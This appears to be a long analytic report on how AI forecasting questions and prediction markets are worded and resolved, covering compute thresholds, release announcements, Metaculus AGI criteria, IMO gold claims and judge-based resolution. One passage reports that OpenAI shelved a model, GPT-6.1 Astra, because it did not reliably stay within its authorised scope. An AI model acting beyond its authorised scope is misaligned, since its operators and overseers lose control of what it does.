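FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the requirement at 91 days. That is slightly too few, because a quarter of 365 is 91.25 and 91 days is only 24.9% of the year. If an open model led alone for 49 days and tied for 84, its total would be 91 days, counting each tied day as half. On a strict reading, the question would then resolve No by a quarter of a day.

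The forecast was 13%. FutureSearch first estimated a 35–45% chance that an open model would reach first place at all in 2027, which no open model had done outright on these broad indices. The 13% forecast therefore implies roughly a one in three chance that, if one does, open models will hold first place for long enough. The median lead lasts only about seven weeks, so open models would need nearly two typical leads, which don't have to be consecutive or belong to the same model.

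The minimum duration therefore cuts the probability to about a third of what it would be for "first on at least one day". FutureSearch gave open models a fair chance of leading briefly, but someone who saw only the headline figure of 13% could conclude that it thought they had little chance of catching up. FutureSearch made the forecast in mid-2026, when the best open model was nine points behind on the index.

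### Training compute

Some definitions are based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, instead of its test scores. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

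For many models, the number of operations is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold and below California's. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count.

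Epoch AI's May 2026 table includes compute estimates and says how confident it is in each.

| Model | Estimated operations | Confidence | Index score | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 | Yes | No |
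| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Likely | None | No | No |

If these estimates are right, GPT-5 is not a frontier model under California's threshold, though it scored higher than Grok 4, which is. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, with about 1/86 of the compute. GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold and will stay there however outdated it becomes. A compute threshold is a poor way to identify the most capable models, but it can still be useful to a regulator because a developer knows before training starts whether a model will cross it.

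A relative version would require, for example, at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run at the time. If Grok 4 was the largest in August 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of its compute puts the threshold at 5.0 × 10²⁵, which GPT-5 met. But if Grok 4 used a third more compute than estimated, the threshold was 6.7 × 10²⁵ and GPT-5 missed it. The relative rule depends on estimates for both models, and both estimates are speculative.

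Companies that make closed models mostly don't disclose their training compute. Epoch AI's table has no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a comment under its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The best estimates are therefore for open models, which are often well below the thresholds. Even these estimates can be too imprecise to show whether a model meets a threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 3% below the EU's threshold, so a small error could mean that the model is above it.

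A forecasting question can avoid this problem by naming an outside estimate, such as Epoch AI's, as its resolution source. Forecasters are then predicting Epoch AI's estimate, which may differ from the compute the company used. The rules also need to specify whether a "Speculative" estimate counts, which date's table to use, and what happens if the entry is blank. If a blank means No, the question could resolve No even after a company trained the largest model in the world, because the company published nothing about it. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model crosses the threshold, so these notifications are another possible source, but a resolver could use one only if somebody made it public.

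## Public announcement as the trigger

Companies rarely publish their training compute, but they do publicise new models, so many questions use an announcement as the trigger. An announcement is dated and public, which leaves the resolver little to work out. But a company trains a model, tests it, announces it, opens it to some users and finally opens it to everyone, and question writers often don't distinguish between these events.

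In 2026 these events were sometimes weeks or months apart, and some never happened. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March. Anthropic announced the model in April but restricted who could use it, and METR added it to its public chart of time horizons in May. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had tested GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to release it in October, but shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

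OpenAI also has an unreleased mathematics model that the public knows only through its results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 of the model's manuscripts, as TNW reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs that a computer program can check, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. A question asking whether an AI system would write a publishable proof by 7 October could have resolved Yes if an announcement was enough, but No if outsiders had to be able to run the system.

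### What counts as a release

Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE*, the terms for contracts on new models, requires a named organisation to release a named model to the public after the contract opens and before a set date. A closed beta doesn't count, but a release to only some paid members does. The developer is the resolution source.

The terms don't define "closed beta", so traders could dispute how to classify a model like Claude Mythos Preview. If the selected users pay for access, a trader holding Yes could call this a release to some paid members, and a trader holding No could call it a closed beta. The phrase "to the public" doesn't settle the dispute, because a release can count under the contract even if most of the public can't use the model.

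The developer also chooses the model's name. If a contract is about "GPT-7" and OpenAI sells its next big model as GPT-6.5, the contract resolves No however good the model is. The contract would resolve Yes if OpenAI gave the name GPT-7 to a minor update, because the terms set no standard of performance. OpenAI can also skip a name, as it did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was on the Artificial Analysis index by 18 November, so a trader who had bet on GPT-6.1 could have correctly predicted that OpenAI would soon have a better model and still lost.

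The developer also controls the date. If a launch slips from 31 December to 1 January, a contract with the deadline "before 1 January" resolves No instead of Yes, and people inside the company will know about the delay first. The contract is still useful to people who want to know about the launch itself. A business planning to build on a new model, for example, needs to know when it can buy access, not when the model first worked in a laboratory. The contract misleads only people who treat its price as a forecast of capability.

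### Metaculus' two AGI questions

Two of Metaculus' best-known AI questions combine an announcement with tests of capability. They ask when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". People commonly cite both as forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The weaker question dates from January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, posted it. An older copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, doesn't have "weakly" in the headline. It requires a single system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

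- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the AI from a person by conversation, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, using only images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

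The question about general AI has harder criteria, which only some people need to be able to meet. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question for Manifold's traders, lists them:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware
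- average at least 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, counting only one answer to each

Even these criteria have changed. The Metaculus text saved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* in February 2026 requires the 90% average on MMLU but sets no minimum for each subject. A system that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject would pass under Metaculus' wording and fail under Manifold's, although Manifold's market is supposed to use the same criteria as Metaculus.

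For both the weakly general AI question and the general AI question, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could meet the criteria is enough, even if nobody has seen it do so. If people dispute the claim on the weakly general AI question, the question's author and two AI experts vote. Such a vote alone can also resolve the general AI question.

However the question resolves, the answer is the date when somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities. Suppose a company finishes a system in October 2027, describes it publicly in March 2028 and demonstrates it in June, and the experts vote in September. The question resolves to March 2028, because the date doesn't depend on when the system was "devised" or "tested", even though both words are in the headline.

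Forecasters have pointed out for years that parts of the weaker question are out of date. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, notes that the prize has ended. The last contest, in 2019, had no judges. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as Ambiguous. The weaker question can still be resolved because it requires a test "of the type" that would win the prize, and Metaculus' administrators have said they take this to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The LessWrong post calls this the hardest of the four criteria, because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail.

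The SAT criterion has also become outdated. The older wording required the training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. A developer that trains on much of the internet would struggle to promise that, and a later wording drops the limit.

Another difficulty is that no company has much reason to work on Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game. *Is weakly general AI already possible*, a LessWrong discussion from the time of GPT-4, suggests that if OpenAI could already build a qualifying system, most of the remaining uncertainty would be about when somebody found it worthwhile. One commenter thought this underrated the Turing test, but agreed that the other criteria were relatively easy. If this is right, forecasters are partly predicting whether a developer will ever spend money on the game.

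These criteria are also very different from what most people mean by AGI. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet all four of the weaker criteria without being able to do anyone's job, and the harder list adds one physical task but no long projects. Another system that did most office work could still fail both lists because it had never learned the game or assembled the car. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* loses this detail in its headline, since the forecast was for the weaker question. The median forecast was then January 2026, and the question remained open after that month passed.

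The medians have moved a lot since then. The table takes them from copies of Metaculus' pages on three dates.

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The two Metaculus medians were more than four and a half years apart in June 2026 and just over three years apart by October. Forecasters still disagree widely. In the October copy, the middle half of the forecast for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

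For weakly general AI, the middle half starts on 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the copy, so forecasters were giving about a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. Some had probably not updated their forecasts. But the rules allow a past date. If somebody decided in 2027 that a system announced in summer 2026 met all the criteria, the question would resolve to summer 2026.

Looser wording produces very different forecasts. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* resolves Yes if somebody creates and publicly announces a system that can in theory do any intellectual task a human can. It stood at 3% in May 2026. A month later, Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI about a 25% chance of arriving by 11 November. The two groups may not have disagreed about the technology, because the Metaculus question was about four tests while Manifold's was about something close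 to a human mind.

Other questions depend only on whether a company claims to have built AGI, with no test of the system. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the answer was No. Another question was whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI, and that October forecasters put the probability at 1%. Such questions are easy to resolve, but forecasters have to predict what a company's managers will decide to announce.

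### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. It has been the best test of announcement rules so far, because people had written many different questions about when an AI would win gold.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the same for a version of Gemini Deep Think two days later. Both models scored 35 points out of 42 by solving the same five problems. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers by the criteria they use for students, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs and required them to agree.

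OpenAI's grade was therefore self-reported, but this is a small weakness here because both companies published their proofs, so mathematicians could check them. OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, lists the conditions as two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Outsiders couldn't confirm those conditions or run the model. According to the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI didn't plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months.

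A question about which company would be first to announce gold would have resolved to OpenAI. If it had required official grading, Google would have had the better claim. Questions only about whether an AI would win gold differed even more.

| Question | What it required beyond the score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, gold by the end of 2025 | Either of two named people acknowledges it | Probably resolved Yes |
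| Manifold, AI accessible before the contest | Outsiders can run the AI | Resolved No on 29 July 2025 |
| Polymarket, gold in 2025 | Either of two named competitions shows it | Yes traded at 0.1 cents |
| Manifold, publicly available model before 2026 | The public can query the model | 91% in December 2025 |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | The AI is open source | Still open in August 2025 |

The Polymarket contract had about $1 million in volume. Under the first sentence of its rules, reproduced on Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, it resolves Yes if "any AI" gets a gold medal. But the rules then require one of two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad prize, to show that an AI has won. The Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source before the contest began, and neither company's model was. A trader who read only the first sentence would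 have expected a Yes resolution in July. The final trades imply that the contract resolved No.

The smaller markets depended on whether people outside the lab could use the model. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) was lenient, requiring only that some outsiders could run the AI, but the winning models were still private. Manifold's *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?* allowed a later attempt if the developer hadn't trained the model on the problems. Its price reached 91% after a DeepSeek model did well enough in late 2025, more than four months after the first announcements. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was stricter still, and in August 2025 its median forecast was a year away.

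Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* instead applied its deadline to news coverage, requiring reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest. OpenAI and Google both met the deadline, but a company that spent five weeks checking its proofs would have missed it.

### How two people wrote the rules for a bet

The first market in the table came from a bet between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Yudkowsky saw that a formal condition, the open-source requirement, could produce a No even if the capability existed. He called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and based his own forecast on the capability.

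Yudkowsky and Christiano never fully agreed on the deadline. Yudkowsky's forecast was for a capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's was for an AI built before the July 2025 contest. Christiano thought he would have said 10% instead of 8% if the AI had until the end of the year to attempt the problems.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, when the market stood at 45%, Christiano explained how he would judge it. His comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* makes a "credible public announcement" the evidence, but it also tries to stop a company from producing success by choosing what to announce:

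- The AI must exist before the contest, and nobody may adjust it after seeing the problems.
- A company can't make a hundred separate attempts and report the one that won gold.
- The AI gets four and a half hours for each day's problems. If the company won't disclose the time and the design appears to benefit from a lot of computing, Christiano assumes it took longer.
- There is no partial credit, but he accepts the company's own grading if it looks defensible.
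- If the attempt comes within a week of the contest, the company gets the benefit of the doubt about later adjustments. After that he becomes more suspicious.

The rule about repeated attempts matters most. If an AI had a 5% chance of gold on each attempt, its chance of at least one gold in a hundred independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A company could then truthfully announce a gold medal for an AI that fails 95% of the time.

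*I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another public bet, made against Michael Vassar on terms similar to the Metaculus question's but without the open-source condition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would settle any disagreement. A closed model like OpenAI's or Google's could therefore win the bet in July 2025, while the Metaculus question stayed open.

Even a verified gold medal may be weak evidence of where the frontier is. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold or won it comfortably, so the success of a medal forecast depended partly on which problems the organisers picked.

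### The Olympiad claims of 2026

Polymarket opened a new market for 2026 with the same two resolution sources. An unofficial copy of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* showed Yes at 61% in May. Another unofficial copy, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, showed No at 78.5% by August, after the contest.

Yet AI systems had apparently done better than the year before. According to the summary on the August copy, official graders verified perfect scores of 42 for models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, and independent analysts got perfect scores from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The summary looks machine-written, so its claim about official grading needs confirmation. But the price of Yes fell by about 40 points during a summer of reported successes. Traders had presumably learned from 2025 that the contract depends on two particular competitions, and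 that a company's announcement doesn't count unless one of them recognises it.

### Announced scores and later tests

A company's announced result can also differ from what outsiders find when they test the model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the released model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test.

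This doesn't show that OpenAI invented the first number. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a stronger harness, and the two tests covered different sets of problems. The released o3 was also not the same model that OpenAI had tested in December. But a question with a 20% bar and a deadline at the end of 2024 would have resolved Yes if the developer's announcement was enough, and No if it required an independent test of a public model. Under the second rule, the answer would still have been No in April.

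The Olympiad and o3 results suggest different rules for different evidence. Mathematicians can check a published proof even if they never see the model. Outsiders can't check a score on a private test until they can run the model or a trusted body runs it for them. A question can therefore fairly safely accept an announcement backed by published proofs, but should wait for confirmation of a private test score.

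### Capabilities that stay private

Developers announce successes much more readily than failures, and they choose when to announce them. An announcement rule therefore uses the date a capability was publicized. The capability must have existed earlier, and the delay can vary.

Changes in the delay between reaching a milestone and announcing it can make progress look faster or slower than it is. Suppose a company reaches one milestone in January 2026 and the next in January 2027. If it announces the first after six months and the second after one month, the announcements come in July 2026 and February 2027. The milestones then appear to be seven months apart instead of twelve.

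The bias also affects how far behind open models appear to be. If a closed model first works in January and its developer releases it in April, an open model that matches it in August is four months behind by release date but seven months behind by capability. Restricted access has a similar effect. Suppose an open model scores 50 on an index, the best closed model on general sale scores 55, and a restricted model scores 65. Under the rule "within eight points of the leader", the open model is frontier-level only if the question ignores the restricted one. If it does, a company could make open models count as frontier-level by withholding its best model from sale.

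Some capabilities may stay private for a long time. Before the 2025 Olympiad, a trader on Manifold argued that a developer might keep a gold-medal AI secret for longer if people saw it as a close precursor to powerful AGI. OpenAI and Google instead announced their results within days of the contest. But a gold medal is good publicity, and a company might wait longer to announce that its model was unusually good at breaking into computers.

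A forecasting question has to rely on public evidence, and for an unreleased model the developer's announcement is often the only evidence available. If a company trains a remarkable model and tells no one, the resolver has no evidence for Yes. A rule that depended on what every laboratory had actually built would leave most questions unresolved.

This is a good reason to require an announcement, but not to use its date as the date of the capability. Christiano's rule requires the AI to exist before the contest but allows the evidence to arrive afterwards. A question on whether a capability exists by 31 December could likewise accept evidence published up to the following June. This would mean waiting six months for the answer, and the developer's claim about when the model was ready would still need some support, such as dated test records.

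If the question does require an announcement by the deadline, forecasters have to estimate two things. Leaving aside false claims,

P(Yes) = P(the capability exists by the deadline) × P(somebody announces it by then, if it exists)

A forecaster who thinks the capability has a 60% chance of existing, and that a developer would then have a 70% chance of announcing it in time, should forecast 42%. A reader who takes that 42% as the chance that the capability will exist underestimates it by 18 points.

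## Questions settled by informal judgement

An announcement can show that a model exists and when it came out, but someone still has to decide whether it is good enough to count as frontier-level. Some question writers leave that decision to the overall impression of one person or a panel, often called a vibe-based judgement.

A single decision about the word "frontier" can greatly change forecasters' scores. In October 2023 RyanBeck and colleagues asked whether there would be a frontier open-source AI model on 1 January of several later years, as part of Metaculus' *Effective Institutions Project* (2023), a series about the world's most important institutions. Metaculus resolved the question as No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. It had annulled the question for 2026 by early November 2025, so the reason can't have been a close contest between models on 1 January 2026.

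On 27 December 2024, five days before the second date, forecasters answering RyanBeck and colleagues' question gave a 15% chance for 2025, 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028. They could already see nearly every model that might qualify for 2025. Some probably hadn't updated their forecasts for the latest releases, but much of the remaining uncertainty must have been about what would count as frontier. On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, a 15% forecast scores 1.445 after a Yes, whereas it would have scored 0.045 after a No.

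The same decision affected a second question, Metaculus' *AI Wins Coding Competition in 2024?*, which collected two forecasts of frontier open-source AI, one for if an AI won the competition and one for if none did. Both stood at 20%, so the 18 forecasters apparently thought the competition had no bearing on open models. Metaculus decided that no AI had won, annulled the first forecast and resolved the second as Yes. The Yes must have come from the 2025 part of RyanBeck's question, the only part with that answer. Another conditional question, Metaculus' *EU Regulations on Foundation Models?*, depends in the same way on the answer for 2028.

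### What an overall impression draws on

Some evidence comes from reviewers who use the models every day. Late in 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "the latest frontier model" but said in the same paragraph that he was still mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He thought Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways. If Mowshowitz were the judge, a question asking whether Astra is a frontier model would resolve Yes, but one asking whether it is the best model to use would probably resolve No.

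Which model people use also depends on price. Mowshowitz quotes estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how much use a $200 monthly subscription buys, valued at the prices developers pay. Anthropic's Claude Ultra plan includes up to $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 but only $2,460 worth of Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's $200 plan includes about $3,540 worth of GPT-6.2 Astra. A heavy user might therefore choose Opus 5.5 for most work even while believing another model is more capable, so a judge who asks developers which model they use has to separate quality from price.

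People can learn a new model's reputation sooner than they can gain experience using it. In July 2026, Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, discussed a new group of open models in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. He called public benchmarks a very poor measure of capability but said the "online vibe" around the new models was strong. He expected the size of the remaining gap to become clearer within weeks. A judge who had to answer on the day of a release would have little to go on except other people's first impressions. Many of those impressions may repeat the same few reviews, so fifty enthusiastic posts can provide much less evidence than fifty separate tests.

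People also compare a new model with older ones they remember. On Manifold, a market about whether open-source AI will remain at least a year behind stood at 75%, but one trader called the idea of a one-year gap "demonstrably untrue". The trader matched three open models with closed ones:

- Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, was roughly on par with GPT-3.5, from November 2022.
- Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, was fully on par with the early GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023.
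- DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, was far ahead of anything released before September 2024.

These comparisons imply lags of about eight, eight and four and a half months. All are longer than Epoch AI's measured average of 3.5 months but well under a year. The result depends on which closed model the judge considers a fair match. If a judge thought Llama 2 was only as good as a model six months older than GPT-3.5, its lag would be 14 months and the one-year gap would have existed in 2023. The trader admitted that the benchmarks of that time weren't great and relied on the two models being "firmly in the same league".

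The 75% price is also weak evidence that most people disagreed with the trader. Only 16 people had traded in the market, and some of them may have been predicting how its creator would measure the gap.

### When the creator decides

A Manifold question can officially resolve on its creator's impression. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that open-source models would soon be "unbeatable". Manifold's *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* resolves Yes if, at the end of 2025, it is "decisively clear (in the judgment of Eliezer Yudkowsky)" that open models are more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones. According to the description, this could happen if open models fill all the leaderboards and the successors to GPT-4 and Claude are far behind, or if most business spending on running AI models seems to go to open ones. If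 it is hard to tell, the question resolves No.

The default matters because open models could be better without being decisively better. Suppose a trader gave them a 40% chance of being ahead at the end of 2025, and thought Yudkowsky would find this decisively clear in a quarter of those cases. The trader should then have put the chance of a Yes resolution at 10%. Manifold's price was 12% in September 2024 and still only 15% in April 2025, after DeepSeek-R1 came out. Traders could have agreed with those prices and still thought open models were fairly likely to catch up.

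The default also suits LeCun's claim. Yudkowsky points out in his description that "unbeatable" shouldn't be subtle, and it would be strange to call open models unbeatable if a well-informed person couldn't tell whether they were ahead.

In July 2025 a trader asked whether "open source" covered downloadable models with restrictive licences, such as Llama. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't quibble about such terms, and according to Manifold's summary of his comment, Llama would probably count. RedMonk or Mozilla might have excluded Llama, but the market was about whether freely available models would beat closed ones, so a dispute about licences would have been a distraction.

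Traders found it harder to agree on cost. One argued in early 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was already the best model for its price, which seemed to satisfy "more cost-efficient". Another replied that neither of the two detailed conditions had been met. The first trader accepted this, but complained that the market would resolve No even if open models met the spirit of the question. Late in the year, when Yes was trading at about 1%, a trader revived the argument by pointing out that the open model Kimi K2 Thinking matched or beat the best closed models at about a quarter of the cost.

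A large cost advantage can even make the spending condition harder to meet. If open models cost a quarter as much as closed ones for the same work and do 75% of it, their share of spending is

(0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1) = 43%.

They would need to do more than 80% of the work to receive most of the money. Nobody could measure the shares properly because, as one trader said, businesses don't publish what they spend on running models. Another thought companies would pay twice as much for a more reliable service, in which case spending would partly reflect hosting quality.

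The market resolved No at the start of 2026, after 403 people had traded. This was reasonable under the detailed conditions, because closed models still led the main leaderboards. The resolution doesn't settle whether open models were better value.

#### Small judgements inside numerical questions

Creators also use judgement to stop odd cases from deciding numerical questions. Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025) is about the number of parameters, which a resolver can usually look up. When the market opened, the largest open-weight model was Kimi K2, with one trillion parameters. But anybody can create a huge, useless model, so the market counts only models that are "pretty good". The creator gives a file of 100 trillion random numbers as an example of one that wouldn't count.

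This clause excludes the random file, but the creator must still decide whether a large model of middling quality counts. Traders gave a 65% chance to a model of at least two trillion parameters and 21% to one of at least five trillion. If a company released a five-trillion-parameter model that performed worse than Kimi K2, traders would have to guess whether the creator would accept it.

On another Manifold market, a collection of AI predictions for 2026, the creator clarifies some answers in advance and resolves the rest by "best judgement". One answer is that SSI, an AI company, will release a product. The clarification requires a generally available AI product with no waiting list, and excludes hats and clothing. This rules out the easiest way to meet the wording but not the intent, though people could still dispute whether a research demonstration is a product.

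#### Several leaderboards and a majority

Manifold's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* (2026) combines three leaderboards to reduce the role of judgement. It uses the Artificial Analysis index, Arena and a tool from LM Council that compares models across more than 20 benchmarks. If they disagree, the winner is the company whose model "appears most frequently at the top".

In January, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first, while Arena ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first. If nothing changed, LM Council's table would therefore decide the result. But the table displays more than 20 separate benchmarks and doesn't necessarily have one overall winner. A resolver might average the scores or count how often each model comes first, and the winning company can depend on the method. If model A scores 90, 90 and 30 on three tests and model B scores 85, 85 and 80, A comes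 first twice but B has the higher average.

The rule also fails if each source has a different leader. That was realistic because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led some coding tests at the time. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been equally likely to lead the third table, the chance of a three-way tie would have been one in three. In a tie, the creator would have had to go back to the market's opening reference to the "most widely-cited" independent sources and decide whose citations mattered most. OpenAI stood at 51%, Google at 21% and Anthropic at 13%, but with only six traders those prices carry little information.

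#### A market that pays out a probability

Creators can even resolve a question to their own probability estimate. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* resolves Yes if an AI system does better than Metaculus' forecasters before 2026. If nobody demonstrates this, and no negative result appears in the last three months of 2025, the market's creator, Jacob Pfau, resolves it to "my subjective credence that this could be done". If he thinks there is a 60% chance it could be done, a Yes share pays 60% of its full value.

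A price in this market is therefore a mixture:

price = P(an AI demonstrably succeeds) + P(neither result appears) × (Pfau's expected credence)

Suppose a trader puts 10% on a demonstrated success, 20% on a negative result and 70% on neither, and expects Pfau to say 60% if neither happens. The trader should pay 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 52%. The market stood at 51% in mid-December 2025, down from 60% on Manifold in April. Someone who read only the headline could take 51% to be the chance that an AI would beat the forecasters before 2026, although the trader in this example put only 10% on a demonstrated success.

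Pfau had to clarify what he would be judging. He first proposed that the AI should do better on average for at least half of Metaculus' questions. After a trader found this confusing, Pfau proposed a more exact version. He would judge what one engineer could achieve in four months by adapting an AI built before 2026, measured by the average Brier score on all of Metaculus' yes/no questions. He invited objections to both versions and gave traders a week to object to the later one.

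The two versions can give different answers. Suppose an AI has an average score of 0.10 on half the questions, where the Metaculus forecasters average 0.14, and 0.22 on the other half, where they average 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the AI beats the forecasters on half the questions and arguably passes the first version. It fails the second because it averages 0.16 over all the questions and the forecasters average 0.15.

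Pfau also promised not to trade. This removed a conflict of interest, since a creator who owned Yes shares could profit by reporting a higher credence. But a casual remark from him about how well AI was doing might still move the price more than an experiment would.

Even good evidence might leave Pfau uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes developers who say that their adapted models have made large profits on prediction markets and in the stock market. Its author believes them. But profits can come from choosing which questions to bet on, while Pfau's test covers every yes/no question on the site. He would have to decide how strongly such profits suggest that a model would do well on his test.

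### Panels and councils

A panel makes the answer less dependent on one person's habits. Metaculus' *On December 31st, 2024, which organization will have the most intelligent publicly* leaves the decision to members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. Late that December, the forecast was 81% for OpenAI, 15.4% for Anthropic and 3.2% for Google, though only ten people had answered. Google had regained first place on Arena on 21 November, so respondents evidently didn't expect the panel to copy Arena. That fits the question's wording, since "most intelligent" suggests reasoning ability, which a panel can weigh more heavily than how pleasant a chatbot's answers are.

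If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 90% of the time. With five judges, the figure rises to 94%. Judges of AI models are unlikely to be independent, though, because they read the same reviews and see the same leaderboards. If all five believed the same misleading review, the panel would be no better than one of them.

*AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023), a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, suggests a standing "resolution council" that would investigate questions with no other resolution source and give its best estimate. Examples include how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models by 2040, which it probably won't disclose, and what share of patents will be for designs that come mainly from AI.

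Sempere estimates how much labour AI has automated by comparing the hours people worked in 2023 with the hours they would need later to produce the same things or close substitutes. If 100 hours of work in 2023 took 40 hours in 2035, automation would be 60%. On the list, a restaurant's ordering screen counts as a close enough substitute for a waiter, even though it doesn't do everything a waiter does. A council would have to make thousands of similar decisions or find a reasonable sample.

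One question on the list resembles the one about frontier open models but sets a much higher bar. It is about the time from the creation of an AI that could automate 65% of current labour until an equally capable open-source model is available. It has the list's highest importance rating but is marked as possibly too hard to resolve.

A council is most useful when better evidence will arrive later. For example, council members in 2040 could examine spending records that forecasters in 2024 couldn't see. According to the list, a council partly defeats the purpose of a question about how much risk of human extinction a particular training run creates, because its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. The resolution would then mostly reflect the council's opinion.

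Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* replaces the council with one informed person. It asked forecasters to predict what someone called Buck would estimate, once informed, for the computing power of the largest training run before 2030. The idea is that a crowd can approximate with little effort an answer that would take an expert a lot of work. The 23 forecasters had a median of 12.3 in the question's units, and the middle half of the forecast ran from about 9 to 16. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. A question like this depends on the named person making the estimate as well as on the subject itself.

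The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, counts AGI as having arrived once most of its panellists agree that it exists. This avoids relying on a test that may become outdated, such as an Atari game, but the date it produces is when the panel's majority opinion changed. If 45% of a panel accepted a system as AGI in 2030 and 52% accepted the same system in 2032, AGI's arrival would be dated to 2032. Replacing a few sceptical panellists could also create a majority, even if neither AI nor anyone's opinion had changed.

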